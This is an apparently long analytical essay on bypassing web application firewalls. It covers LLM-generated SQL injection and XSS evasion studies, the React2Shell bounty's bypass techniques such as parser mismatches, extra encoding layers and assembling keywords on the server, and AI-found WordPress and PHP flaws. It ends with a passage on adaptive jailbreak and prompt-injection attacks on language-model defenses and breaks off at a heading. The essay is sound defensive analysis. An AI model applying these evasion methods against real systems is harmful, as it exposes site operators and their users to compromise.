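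Against a customized version of ModSecurity that protected real student records, random guessing found its first SQL injection bypass after about five blocked attempts, while the learning-based RAT took about eight. Over a run of 30,000 requests, though, RAT needed an average of 2.8 requests per bypass, compared with 13.6 for random guessing. Amouei and colleagues did not check whether the attacks would work on an application behind the firewalls, so some of their successes may not be true bypasses.

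### Language models since 2025

*GenXSS* (Babaey and Ravindran, 2025) used language models to write cross-site scripting attacks, in which an attacker gets a website to deliver a malicious script to a visitor's browser. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 264 attacks, of which 220 worked on a deliberately vulnerable test page. The firewall ModSecurity, using the Core Rule Set, let through 174 of the 220 (reported as 80%), and AWS WAF let through 219. Google's Gemini Pro wrote 140 working attacks, of which 104 passed ModSecurity.

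These rates are weak evidence of how hard it is to find a first bypass, because the prompts contained handwritten attacks that already got past the firewall and the models produced variations on them. Babaey and Ravindran left out attacks in which the website stores the script, because they had no working bypass to use as an example. They also don't state the paranoia level, which can change the result completely.

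Karakoc and Yilmaz (2026), in *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures*, show how much it matters. They compared seven attack generators, six of them built on language models, against ten firewalls. The experiments produced 240,000 SQL injection attacks, and each generator's score comes from runs of 1,000 attacks. The best generator's headline bypass rate was 22.73%, but that average includes a separate test of whether a MySQL database would run the attack. Leaving the database test out lowers the figure to 18.6% and puts a different generator first, at 20.6%. Both averages hide enormous differences between firewalls:

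| Firewall | Share passing, lowest to highest of seven generators | Share passing, two generators given 11 published attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ModSecurity, paranoia level 1 | 0–16% | 40–50% |
| ModSecurity, levels 2 and 3 | 0–0.3% | 0–1% |
| Coraza, level 1 | 0–15% | 0.02–1.2% |
| Coraza, levels 2 and 3 | 0–2.1% | 0–1.1% |
| Cloudflare | 7–50% | 9–46% |
| AWS WAF | 0–33% | 41–51% |
| Two research classifiers | 38–92% | 63–90% |

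Raising ModSecurity from level 1 to level 2 cut the highest pass rate from 50% to 1%. Karakoc and Yilmaz did not measure how many legitimate requests the stricter levels would block. At level 1, with the same version of the Core Rule Set, one generator got 50% of its attacks past ModSecurity and 0.02% past Coraza, so the software that applies the rules, or its setup, seems to matter as much as the rules.

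Karakoc and Yilmaz read the 813 attacks counted as successes in the 16% figure for ModSecurity and judged that 11% were malformed and 29% posed no real threat. Excluding those lowers the success rate to about 10%.

The near-zero rates at higher levels don't rule out a bypass. One generator produced 5,000 distinct attacks without getting any past ModSecurity at level 2, which puts its chance per attempt below about 0.06% with 95% confidence. RAT found its bypasses in a collection where only 0.007% of attacks could pass. The 2026 generators used feedback from other models or from the database, but did not adjust their attacks based on the firewalls' responses. Karakoc and Yilmaz also used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which were old by May 2026, and current models would probably do better.

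### What cuts a search short

Chi, of the security company Sangfor, said in the 2022 talk *Bridging the Gap Between Research and Practice in Intelligently Bypassing WAF* that laboratory tools disappoint in practice partly because many rewritten attacks no longer run on the server. Chi's other reason was that commercial firewalls block the address of anyone who makes too many attempts. Bod agrees that automated searches for a bypass are easy to detect, and advises testers to look first for configuration mistakes that let them avoid the firewall altogether.

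Address blocking hinders a blind search much more than a guided one. If a firewall bans an address after 20 blocked requests, blind guessing at RAT's ModSecurity target would use up about 700 addresses, while RAT's guided search would use up seven. Prepared attackers can rent addresses from cloud providers, so the ban would hinder them only slightly, though it would stop careless ones.

Attackers can also avoid an address ban by practicing elsewhere. Chi's team trained its program on firewalls in its own laboratory before using it on others, and claims a success rate of almost 100% against "several mainstream" firewalls, without naming them or describing the tests. Wu and colleagues give better evidence. They developed attacks on a model trained to imitate ModSecurity, which is free software, and sent them to seven other firewalls. Against one of these, NAXSI, the attacks were only a little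 less effective than those developed specifically against it. NAXSI blocked 27% of the SQL injections, compared with 25% of those developed against it, and 65% of the cross-site scripting attacks, compared with 53%.

The WAPP researchers found that the type of attack matters too. They sent 11 variants of known attacks to Coraza at the recommended threshold and the lowest paranoia level. None of the five SQL injection variants got past the firewall, but all three cross-site scripting variants did, as did two of the three path traversal variants, which try to reach files outside the folders a website is meant to expose. Five failures are weak evidence that the SQL injection rules are sound, since an attacker with a 45% chance per attempt would fail five times in a row about 5% of the time. The five successes among the six other variants are more informative because they required no search.

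### An allowlist learned from traffic

WAPP's own defense is an allowlist of what each field normally contains, which it builds from legitimate traffic. The researchers replayed the five successful variants against two fields, a search box that accepted only letters, digits and spaces, and a page number that had to be a whole number. The allowlist blocked all ten requests, even with the firewall's threshold set so high that its ordinary rules blocked nothing. It accepted two normal requests.

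The test used only ten requests, consisting of five attacks sent twice each. Even if all ten were independent, the result would be compatible with a bypass rate of up to 26%. Nobody adapted the attacks to the allowlist. The better argument for the allowlist is its design, because a field that accepts only whole numbers will reject a script however many variants an attacker tries.

That argument holds only if the firewall applies the right rule to the right field. In a wider test on Juice Shop, a practice application with deliberate flaws, 12 of 100 attacks got through, all on pages whose addresses contained a numeric ID. The attacks changed the address so that it no longer matched the page's rule, and the allowlist never checked the number.

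Free text is much harder to allowlist. By default, WAPP allows a special character only if it appears in at least 90% of a field's legitimate values. For a comment field, only the space qualified, so the allowlist rejected "Great product, arrived on time!" because of its punctuation. It blocked 39 of 50 legitimate comments in a test.

An attacker can also corrupt the allowlist by adding malicious requests to its training data. Without filtering, a username rule learned from clean traffic blocked all ten test attacks, but when malicious requests made up 0.5% of the training data, the rule admitted half of the attacks on average. When WAPP filtered the training data, the rule blocked every attack even at 10% contamination, but it also rejected 12 of 15 legitimate usernames.

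### Rules written automatically

Defenders can use the same search tools to find bypasses first and write rules against them. Wu and colleagues built a system that does this automatically. It generates attacks that pass a firewall, picks out the fragments that make them malicious, groups similar fragments and turns each group into a regular expression. Across eight firewalls, the new rules raised the share of rewritten attacks blocked from 21% to 96%. For SQL injection on ModSecurity, the share rose from 16% to 96%.

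Babaey and Ravindran had GPT-4o write 15 new rules, which blocked 150 of the 174 attacks that had passed ModSecurity, an average of ten per rule. Each rule therefore covers a family of similar attacks rather than a single one.

Neither result shows that the rules block a whole class of bypass, because both teams tested their rules on the same bypasses they had derived them from. A rule can match every collected bypass in a family and still miss a new one that exploits the same parsing mismatch. Even on this easy test, 24 of Babaey and Ravindran's 174 attacks got through.

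The evidence on false alarms is also thin. Both teams report that the new rules blocked no legitimate requests. Babaey and Ravindran tested only 800, so the false alarm rate could still be nearly 0.4%, or almost 4,000 wrongly blocked requests a day on a site that receives a million. Wu and colleagues used a larger set, but much of it is automatically generated requests to a single online shop. They attribute the perfect score to the clear difference between their malicious and harmless examples, but real comments and search queries may not differ as clearly from attacks.

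A fairer test would be to install the new rules, run the attacker again and count the attempts until the next bypass. If the count rose from 142 to 200, the rules would have delayed the attacker by less than a minute at RAT's speed. If it rose to 100,000, they would have blocked most of the bypasses the attacker could find. Neither team ran this test, but the hosting company Vercel came close in December 2025, when it paid outside researchers to attack its firewall while it was still adding rules.

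## The React2Shell firewall bounty of December 2025

Vercel maintains Next.js, a widely used framework for building websites with React, an interface library that Meta created. In late November 2025, the researcher Lachlan Davidson found a flaw in React Server Components, the part of React that runs on a website's server. This part turns text from a visitor's browser back into data the program can use, and it didn't properly check what the text referred to. An attacker could make the server run any code by sending a single request, without logging in. The flaw, known as React2Shell, has the maximum severity score of 10.

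Davidson (2025) says in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that he reported the flaw to Meta on November 29, and that React and Vercel disclosed it and released a patch on December 3. To protect websites until their owners installed the patch, hosting and security companies prepared virtual patches, which are firewall rules that block attacks on a known flaw. Vercel says in *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* that it warned AWS, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare and others in advance, and that every major provider had some protection in place at disclosure. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025) dates the company's rule to December 2.

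### The first two days

Davidson and a friend, Sylvie Mayer, already had a working exploit. After the disclosure, they tried it on companies that pay for reports of security flaws and found that Cloudflare's rule blocked it. Mayer writes on sylvie.fyi that the pair spent about ten hours looking for a version of the attack without the text the rule matched, with little success. Mayer then tried a more general weakness. Cloudflare inspected only the first part of a large request, but Next.js accepted requests much longer than that part, so an attack placed after it got through. Mayer sent the finding to Cloudflare that night.

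The repair caused an outage that lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. On December 5, Cloudflare began raising its inspection limit from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte, the Next.js default. An internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers turned it off through a system that updates every server within seconds, and that change triggered an old bug (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare was still improving its React2Shell rule on December 10.

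The first working public exploit appeared about 30 hours after disclosure. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) confirms that it was available by 4:30 p.m. Eastern time on December 4 and credits it to a researcher called maple3142. Firewall rules may have sped up its development. AWS (2025) had published a rule that customers could install themselves, and Mayer heard from people working with maple3142 that the rule gave them a big clue to how the exploit worked. This account is secondhand but plausible, because attackers can learn what to look for from a rule that customers can read.

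### Fifty thousand dollars per bypass

On the afternoon of December 5, Vercel opened a reward program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Vercel's *React2Shell Security Bulletin* (2025) lists rewards of $25,000 or $50,000, depending on severity, for bypassing the company's protections. Vercel's later account mentions only the $50,000 reward, for each unique technique that bypassed the firewall. To prove a bypass, participants had to run code on a test server and read a secret value stored there.

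116 researchers sent 156 reports. Vercel validated 38, counted 20 unique techniques among them and paid $1 million. The other 18 valid reports were presumably repeats. Mayer counts 23 paid bypasses, which would come to $1.15 million at the full bounty. Vercel gives the total as both "$1 million" and "over $1 million", and the reports are not public, so it's hard to say which count is right.

For each report, Vercel's engineers reproduced the bypass, turned it into an automated test, changed the rules to block it and deployed the new rules worldwide. They shipped 20 updates in the first 48 hours, and the average response time per finding fell from two hours to thirty minutes. AI models helped reproduce the bypasses, which often depended on details that were easy to miss.

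Most reports arrived in the first 24 hours, fewer came in the next 24, and a small number of more sophisticated ones followed. Mayer says the program lasted about a week. If the 20 unique techniques followed the same pattern as the reports, participants found more than ten on the first day and fewer than ten over the next six days. The average gap between new bypasses would then have grown from under two and a half hours to more than 14 hours. The new rules probably caused much of this slowdown, though some researchers may have stopped looking.

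Davidson and Mayer found five of the bypasses. One took them about 12 hours, so the full $50,000 reward would have paid them more than $4,000 for each hour they worked together. Vercel chose the size of the reward, and finding a bypass could cost much less. Mayer suspects that Vercel overestimated how hard its firewall would be to bypass.

### Rules and bypasses take turns

The security company Hacktron earned $170,000 from the program. Its *$170k in Bypasses* (2026) infers the firewall's rules from which requests got through. At first the firewall seemed to split a request into form fields, decode each field and block the request if any field contained a keyword that the exploit needed.

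Hacktron's first three bypasses all interfered with the steps before the keyword check:

- The firewall and Next.js disagreed about where the fields began, so the firewall skipped the part containing the attack.
- A malformed header made the firewall's parser fail, and the firewall let through requests that it couldn't parse.
- The attack used a character encoding that Next.js decoded and the firewall didn't.

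Half a day later, Vercel had changed the rules to reject fields in unexpected encodings and requests that failed to parse. Hacktron then found two more parsing mismatches, one of which defeated the new encoding check. Hacktron concluded that Vercel could never close every mismatch this way.

Vercel seems to have reached the same view. By the end of Hacktron's run, the firewall had stopped splitting requests into fields and instead searched the whole body for the keywords, so differences in how fields were parsed no longer mattered. Hacktron notes that this made the firewall slower and could cause false alarms. For example, the earlier rules had ignored the contents of uploaded files, but now a harmless file containing one of the keywords could get a request blocked.

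Later bypasses exploited React's own format instead of the web request's. *Playing Cat and Mouse with WAF*, a talk by maple3142 and Ginoah, describes ten bypasses, five based on differences in how programs parse web requests and five on new ways of using React's code. One of the later ones made React decode the same text several times, so a firewall that decoded it a fixed number of times would miss an attack with one more layer of encoding. In their reconstruction, Vercel went from two rounds of decoding to four, and then blocked any request that still contained encoded characters. Vercel says it decodes until nothing encoded remains. Either fix is much better than a rule against one particular way of hiding an attack, because it covers any number of layers.

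Davidson and Mayer also found a way to assemble the forbidden keyword on the server, using modules that the application had already loaded, so the complete keyword never appeared in the request. Vercel could detect this by adding another pattern to the list, for text needed at an earlier stage of the attack.

All these bypasses changed how the attack looked or how it reached its target, a built-in JavaScript property called the constructor. A function's constructor lets a running program turn text into new code. According to Vercel, nobody found a version of the exploit that worked without this property.

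### Removing what the exploit needs

Vercel's second layer of defense prevents an attack's text from being run as code while React is rendering a page. Because this layer works inside the application and doesn't inspect the form of the request, it blocks the attack however it is encoded or split up. This makes the runtime change a structural control against React2Shell.

Removing this capability carried little risk of breaking legitimate applications. Vercel expected that none of them would create code this way during rendering, and a trial found none that did.

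Deno, a company that hosts applications and makes software for running JavaScript, had been the first to make such a change. Deno's *React Server Functions / Next.js Vulnerability* says the company protected all the applications on its hosting service on December 2, the day before disclosure. Deno chose this approach because it doubted that a firewall could fully block the flaw without false positives. Vercel's experience largely supports that doubt, although Vercel hasn't published a false-positive rate. Applications on Workers, Cloudflare's hosting service, needed no change because its security model already prevented the exploit from working, according to Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*.

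Vercel adapted Deno's idea to Node.js, the software that runs most JavaScript on servers. The Vercel engineer jrsyo describes building a system to patch "a vast number of old deployments", which were old versions of customers' sites that were still online. jrsyo also says that a firewall bypass "wasn't the end of the world" for the company. The change covered 96% of the traffic on Vercel's platform by the time the company described it publicly, later in December.

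Vercel also logged every time the runtime change was triggered and automatically alerted the security team. An exploit reaches the runtime only if the firewall has let it through, so each log entry would record a bypass used against a real site.

The protection doesn't cover flaws that attackers can exploit without creating code. Within days of the disclosure, researchers examining the same part of React found one flaw that could freeze a server and another that could reveal its source code. Deno's *React / Next.js Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* describes separate mitigations for the first. Vercel told customers that installing the patch was the only complete fix.

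### Was the firewall effective?

Vercel states with "high confidence", based on its logs, that the firewall was "highly effective" against React2Shell. It says the firewall blocked more than six million exploit attempts in the weeks after disclosure, 2.3 million of them within 24 hours. Yet researchers found 20 ways around the same firewall in about a week.

These findings are compatible because they concern different attackers. Someone attacking thousands of sites will usually send the same public exploit to all of them, and one good rule can block millions of copies. The people competing for $50,000 studied a single firewall until they found a gap. A firewall can therefore stop nearly all attacks and still give little protection against a determined expert who targets a particular site.

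The number of blocked requests is therefore weak evidence, because it measures how often attackers tried, not how many succeeded. Many of the requests may not have been attacks. Cloudflare's rules matched 582 million requests between December 3 and 11, and the most common senders included scanners that security companies use to look for vulnerable sites.

Bypasses also circulated outside the bounty program. In *CVE-2025-55182*, Trend Micro counted nearly 145 public exploits of varying quality, some with features for bypassing firewalls. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, counted more than 60 affected organizations by mid-December, according to CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel’s sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell*, which doesn't say where their sites were hosted. In the same article, Vercel's chief technology officer, Talha Tariq, calls the bounty the "best million dollars spent".

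The log is much better evidence than the count of blocked requests because it could show real bypasses. But Vercel hasn't said how many entries it contains or when logging began. The start date matters because the log can't include earlier bypasses, and Vercel's sites seem to have had no second layer of protection in the first days. Vercel staff had said the platform had further protection, but on December 4 Mayer got past the firewall of a Vercel-hosted site and found that the exploit then worked. The early hours were probably the most dangerous, since the exploit had just become public and Vercel had not yet closed the easy gaps.

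On December 6, Vercel strongly encouraged anyone whose application had been online and unpatched at 1 p.m. Pacific time on December 4 to replace the application's secrets, such as passwords and access keys. This suggests Vercel couldn't rule out that attackers had already got in.

The thirty-minute response time has a similar limitation, because it starts when someone reports a bypass. A researcher who wants the reward reports it immediately, but a criminal can keep using it until the defender notices. A firewall alone has no record of which allowed requests were harmful. A runtime alert can replace the missing report if the runtime layer covers the site under attack.

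The two defenses also did not face equally hard tests. Participants could claim the reward only by running code on the test server, so the runtime change cannot have been blocking the winning attacks there. Researchers therefore had a strong incentive to defeat the firewall but none to defeat the runtime layer. Confidence in the runtime layer has to come mainly from its design, and from the fact that no researcher found an exploit that doesn't need the constructor. Vercel did later offer money for attacks on a structural control. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* reports a second $1 million program, in August 2026, for escapes from the isolated environments in which Vercel runs code. A researcher found one, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026).

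### Skilled people and an AI model

The participants who have described their work were skilled and tested ideas by hand, so their times are a poor guide to how long an automated searcher would take. They also had good feedback. Hacktron deployed its own small site on Vercel that displayed what Next.js had received, which let the team compare how the firewall and the application interpreted a request.

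After the program ended, Hacktron gave the same task to Google's AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it had only an example of the attack, the model mostly wasted tokens. Hacktron then gave it a local copy of the firewall, the firewall's rules and a tool for sending test requests. With these, it found every bypass the team had found by hand, and a few more "with the right prompting".

Hacktron doesn't report how many attempts this took, how long it ran or what it cost. The test may have been easier than the original challenge, because Hacktron had reconstructed the rules from the bypasses it already knew. An outside attacker wouldn't normally have Vercel's rules, though the rules of open-source firewalls are public. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and a current model would probably need less help.

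## AI-found flaws in WordPress and PHP and the emergency filters of 2026

In 2026, AI models helped researchers find two flaws in software even more widely used than React. The first, wp2shell, was in WordPress, which runs an estimated 500 million websites. The second, PHP2Shell, was in PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and, by some estimates, about 70% of all sites. Both flaws let an anonymous visitor run code on a server, and security companies rushed out virtual patches for each.

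### Ten hours and $25

Security researcher Adam Kues found wp2shell with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra model. In Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026), Kues describes adapting a prompt that OpenAI had published after the model solved a famous mathematical problem. The instructions were to run up to four agents at once for at least six hours, keep pursuing several different ideas, and have agents check each other's findings. He also deleted WordPress's change history, because models tend to look there for hints instead of reading the code.

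The model reported a SQL injection that an attacker could use without logging in. Kues didn't quite believe it, so he set up a fresh WordPress site on a remote server and asked the model to steal the administrator's email address. It succeeded within a couple of minutes. About four hours later, it had also found a way to turn the injection into full control of the site. Kues needed the next day to understand how the attack worked.

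The whole search used half a week's allowance on a $200 subscription, or about $25. That figure covers one successful run and leaves out Kues's skill and all the searches of WordPress that found nothing, so the average cost of finding such a flaw must be higher. But even if only one run in a hundred succeeded, the model fees would be $2,500 per flaw, half a percent of what the brokers in the title pay.

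The flaw was in an unparameterized database query. WordPress lets a visitor bundle several requests into one. It checked all the requests in a bundle before running any, and a bookkeeping error could pair a request with the wrong check. A value that had not been properly checked then went straight into an SQL command.

### The weekend after the WordPress patch

WordPress released fixed versions on Friday, July 17. Searchlight Cyber announced the flaw the same day in *wp2shell* (2026) but withheld the technical details to give defenders time. But the fix was public, so attackers could compare the new code with the old.

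Patchstack, which protects WordPress sites, saw attacks about 90 minutes after the patch, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). The firewall records in Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) show the first probing of the vulnerable feature at 23:29 UTC and the first clear SQL injection attempt 13 minutes later. The two companies watch different sites, so their first sightings may differ.

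Public exploit tools appeared within hours, according to Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress*. Brandefense's *wp2shell wordpress rce analysis* puts the time from the patch to a working public exploit at under six hours, so holding back the details kept a working exploit out of public view for less than a day. Two other security companies, Calif and Hacktron, had independently reproduced the whole attack before any exploit was public. Searchlight Cyber published its full account on Monday, July 20.

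Whether a site had a firewall rule in time depended on its supplier. Wordfence gave its paying customers a rule on July 17, but free users were not due to get it until August 16, after the standard 30-day delay. Imunify360, which protects servers at hosting companies, was alerted late that Friday and had rules running on all its servers about twelve hours later. Attackers were probably active for much of that time.

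Most of the attacks came later. Imunify360 blocked a few hundred thousand attempts on the first day and more than nine million a day within four days. Its total passed 29 million attempts from over 223,000 addresses. As with React2Shell, these counts measure how often attackers tried. WordPress had forced automatic updates on sites running the affected versions, so most sites were probably no longer vulnerable when the attacks peaked. Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) makes this point about its own figures.

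Some attacks succeeded. Elastic saw command shells start and new plugin folders appear on its customers' web servers, which matches what the public exploits leave behind. Nobody seems to have published a count of compromised WordPress sites.

### A PHP bug first reported in 2020

The PHP flaws took longer to find and much longer to fix. Calif was auditing PHP for Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program that gives open-source projects access to the company's cybersecurity models. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* reports that the work began on July 30 and that the first discovery came on August 1. The team didn't expect to find anything critical because it believed every AI lab had already audited PHP extensively.

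Someone reported the underlying bug in 2020 as a seemingly harmless failure to clean up after PHP ran out of memory. A professional audit found it again in 2024, but nobody proved then that an attacker could exploit it, so the maintainers left it unfixed. The "two years" in the title of Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, refers to the 2024 audit.

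Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that Calif's researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with no special tools and asked it questions based on a similar 2004 PHP flaw they knew of. They then found better variants of the first bug and built reliable exploits for the two most common ways of running PHP. The researchers thought their knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model. Weeks later, Google's security company Wiz independently found the flaws with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol.

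Krazit (2026) explains in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the finders kept the flaws secret because current models can write exploits for a new flaw so quickly. They wanted the fix to be ready at disclosure. The fix took 81 days from Calif's first discovery, and the flaws stayed secret for nearly all of that time.

### The days around the PHP fix

Details leaked on October 20, the day before the planned release. The best records of what followed come from decoys, servers that defenders set up to attract and study attacks. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the findings of Amazon's threat intelligence team, and *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) covers a smaller group of decoys. Cloudflare (2026) describes firewall rules it switched on by default for its customers.

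| Time (UTC) | Relative to the fix | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 17 | 4 days before | First known attempt, on an Amazon decoy | Amazon, in Tsai |
| October 20, 21:57 | 16 hours before | Possible probing of a decoy | OffSeq |
| October 21, 02:00 | 12 hours before | Earliest of several trial exploits | Amazon, in Tsai |
| October 21, 02:00–08:00 | 12 to 6 hours before | More attempts, apparently by several attackers | Amazon, in Tsai |
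| October 21, 13:56 | 4 minutes before | Announcement of firewall rules already in place | Cloudflare |
| October 21, 14:00 | – | Scheduled release of the fixed PHP versions | Tsai |
| October 21, 16:21 | 2 hours after | First clear attempt on a decoy | OffSeq |

Headlines such as *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) are accurate only if "exploitation" includes attempts. Amazon could not tell whether any of the early attempts would have worked on a real server, and OffSeq built its decoys so that no attempt could succeed. OffSeq is also less confident about the October 20 probing, which lacked a telltale part of the later attacks.

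Amazon doesn't know how the October 17 attacker learned of the flaw. A leak is the obvious explanation, but Wiz had found the same flaws without one, so an attacker with a similar model might have too.

Many organizations, including banks in Japan, took their sites offline before the fix was ready instead of relying on filters, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Constantin also reports that the EU's cybersecurity service CERT-EU and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised taking systems offline. Disconnecting a server is a crude structural control that blocks every variation of an exploit but also shuts out customers.

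### What the PHP attackers achieved

By October 22, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Little had changed four days later. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that attackers had opened 35 working command shells on decoys run by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity. Karimi had deliberately made the decoys easy to exploit by having a single process handle every request.

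No successful attacks on real targets were publicly known at that point. Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, had linked a breach at a European government agency to PHP2Shell but withdrew the statement on October 25. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr answered "a firm 'No'" to the question of whether reliable, indiscriminate exploitation was happening.

An attack campaign had already taken full control of 25 systems, some of them in a network affiliated with the US government. Researchers at the Israeli company Dream found traces of it on October 25. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) attributes the campaign to a suspected China-linked attacker using an AI-assisted exploit. On October 28, Palo Alto Networks confirmed attacks on its firewalls. Knott's answer still holds, because the question was about indiscriminate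 attacks and these were targeted.

The 25 systems were 24 firewalls and one management server, all running Palo Alto Networks software, whose management pages use PHP. The Hacker News' *Everything Is a Web Application, Including Your Firewall* (2026), a sponsored article by an instructor at the SANS training institute, explains why they were easier targets than websites. The exploit has to predict where things are in the server's memory, and ordinary servers run different versions of PHP and randomize their memory layouts. Every firewall with a given software version runs identical code. The attacker obtained the software, studied it in advance and prepared for nine versions.

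Busy websites are also harder to attack. Tsai cites the computer scientist Steve Bagley's explanation that the attack must hit the same slot on the server more than once, and other visitors' requests keep changing the order in which the server uses its slots. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reports that PHP2Shell had compromised no WordPress sites by October 30, although more than 22.6 million exposed systems were potentially affected. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, adds that the security company GreyNoise had counted at least six successful exploitations by October 29.

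In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known victims suggests it did. But the security company Trail of Bits has an unreleased exploit that its chief executive calls "production-grade" and says works on standard server setups with several processes under load. If that is true, ordinary websites were vulnerable, and attackers lacked a good exploit. People deciding on October 21 whether to disconnect a bank could not have known how long attackers would go without one.

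The fix also left in place a related flaw that could again let an attacker run code. Arghire (2026) reported it in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* on November 23, 33 days after the release. Publicity about the first two flaws had shown people where to look for a third.

### Did anyone get past the emergency rules?

Nobody seems to have published a bypass of the PHP2Shell firewall rules, and the security companies' accounts of wp2shell don't describe one either. This is weak evidence that the rules were sound. Vercel had paid researchers to report bypasses, and there is no sign of a similar offer for these rules. Attackers also had less need for a bypass, since most WordPress sites had updated automatically and PHP2Shell often failed even on servers without a firewall.

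Imunify360 released several more rule updates in the days after its first, "broadening coverage as the attack changes". That suggests the early rules didn't cover every variant, though the company doesn't say that any attack got through.

The wp2shell rules were probably harder to get around than the early React2Shell ones, which looked for text in the exploit. Two of Imunify360's rules blocked the vulnerable feature, one for each form of its web address. A third was an allowlist that accepted only whole numbers in the fields attackers could use for injection. To get past such rules, an attacker would have to find a form of address that WordPress recognizes and the firewall doesn't. Blocking the feature can break sites that use it legitimately, and Elastic recommends doing so only until the update is installed.

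PHP2Shell had no equally simple target to block. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell Virtual Patching* (2026) describes rules that block known exploit requests, which is an ordinary enumerative defense. Some administrators hoped that switching off one PHP feature would be enough, but Gina Peter Banyard, a PHP core developer, replied that upgrading was the only mitigation.

One Elastic rule detects new code in the WordPress plugin folder, where the first public exploit put its files. Other attackers put theirs in a different folder, which the rule doesn't cover. Elastic's broader rules detect a web server starting a command shell, and they caught the public exploit in a laboratory test. These rules are still lists of suspicious behavior, but attackers can't evade them by renaming or moving a file.

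### What AI changed at each step

AI helped most in finding the flaws. A $25 search found a way into WordPress, which had gone nearly a decade without a comparable flaw. The PHP case is more worrying for maintainers of old software, because two earlier reports had described the bug and nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Every large project has a backlog of bugs that its maintainers consider harmless. If models make it cheap to test which of them an attacker can exploit, that backlog becomes a list of places to search. An expert still had to choose the right questions in the PHP audit, and earlier AI audits had missed the flaw.

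The evidence is less direct for turning a fix into an exploit. The first working public exploit took about 30 hours for React2Shell in December 2025 and under six hours for wp2shell in July 2026. AI may explain part of the difference, but none of the accounts covers how the first public wp2shell exploits were written, and a database injection in readable code is comparatively easy to reconstruct. Knott described the whole industry "throwing their token budgets" at PHP2Shell for almost a week, yet Wiz had still found no public exploit that worked against arbitrary targets by October 29. Two or three cases can't establish a trend, and the time depends heavily on the flaw.

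Measuring from the public fix can also mislead defenders about how much time they have. The first known PHP2Shell attempt came four days before the fix. Searchlight Cyber puts the time from patch to active exploitation of wp2shell at under two days, while Patchstack puts it at 90 minutes, probably because the companies count different things as exploitation. Defenders should plan around the shorter figure, since a filter has to be in place before the first serious attempt.

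AI can also speed up what comes after the first break-in. PHP's disable_functions setting is a blocklist of functions that code on the server may not call. Hosting companies use it to limit the damage when an attacker can run PHP code. A research exploit that starts from wp2shell got around the blocklist and took over the server. Calif's *The WordPress Chain Massacre* reports that building the exploit with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, took under an hour, compared with a few weeks for a skilled person working without it. Such a blocklist may now delay an attacker by hours instead of weeks.

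Automated search should help most with varying an exploit, but the public record has little on this. Dream recovered profiles for each firewall version and logs of the attacks, and described the campaign as AI-assisted, but the published descriptions don't separate the model's work from the attacker's. The firewalls also had a structural control, a Linux feature called SELinux that limits what each program may do. It confined the attacker after the PHP exploit worked, so the attacker needed a second flaw, in the core of Linux, to take full control.

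Advance warning mattered more than AI in getting firewall rules out. Cloudflare had its PHP2Shell rules in place before the official disclosure, whereas Imunify360 started on wp2shell after the fix was public and took twelve hours. Neither Imunify360 nor Wordfence mentions using AI to write its wp2shell rules. Writing a rule faster would have helped Imunify360's customers, but not Wordfence's free users, because Wordfence delayed their access to the rules for commercial reasons.

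Installing the update is the step that AI has changed least. WordPress could push its fix to most sites automatically, but PHP has no equivalent. According to CrowdSec, administrators are held up because they have to test their sites with the new version, schedule the work, or wait for a hosting company or supplier. The hosting company DreamHost had updated its whole network by October 22. US federal agencies had until October 29, eight days after the release. The Palo Alto Networks firewalls ran versions of PHP that the project no longer supports, so their owners could not simply install PHP's own update.

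## Published language-model defenses under adaptive attack

The two main kinds of attack on language models are jailbreaks, which come from the user, and prompt injections, which come from someone else. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads, diverting it from the user's task. Until 2025, researchers usually tested a new defense by running a fixed set of known attack prompts against it and counting how many got through.

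A defense can score well on a fixed test set through memorization. For example, a filter trained on half of a collection of public jailbreaks and tested on the other half can learn phrases that both halves share. An attacker who avoids those phrases may get past it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, observe that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public test sets are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

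Fixed sets of attacks also go out of date. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, count more than 200 cataloged attacks and point out that a frozen benchmark misses any published later. Such tests don't cover attackers who hold a conversation, either. Scale Labs found that people who could talk to a model over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defenses whose reported attack success rates were in the single digits for automated, single-message attacks.

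### Three early search methods

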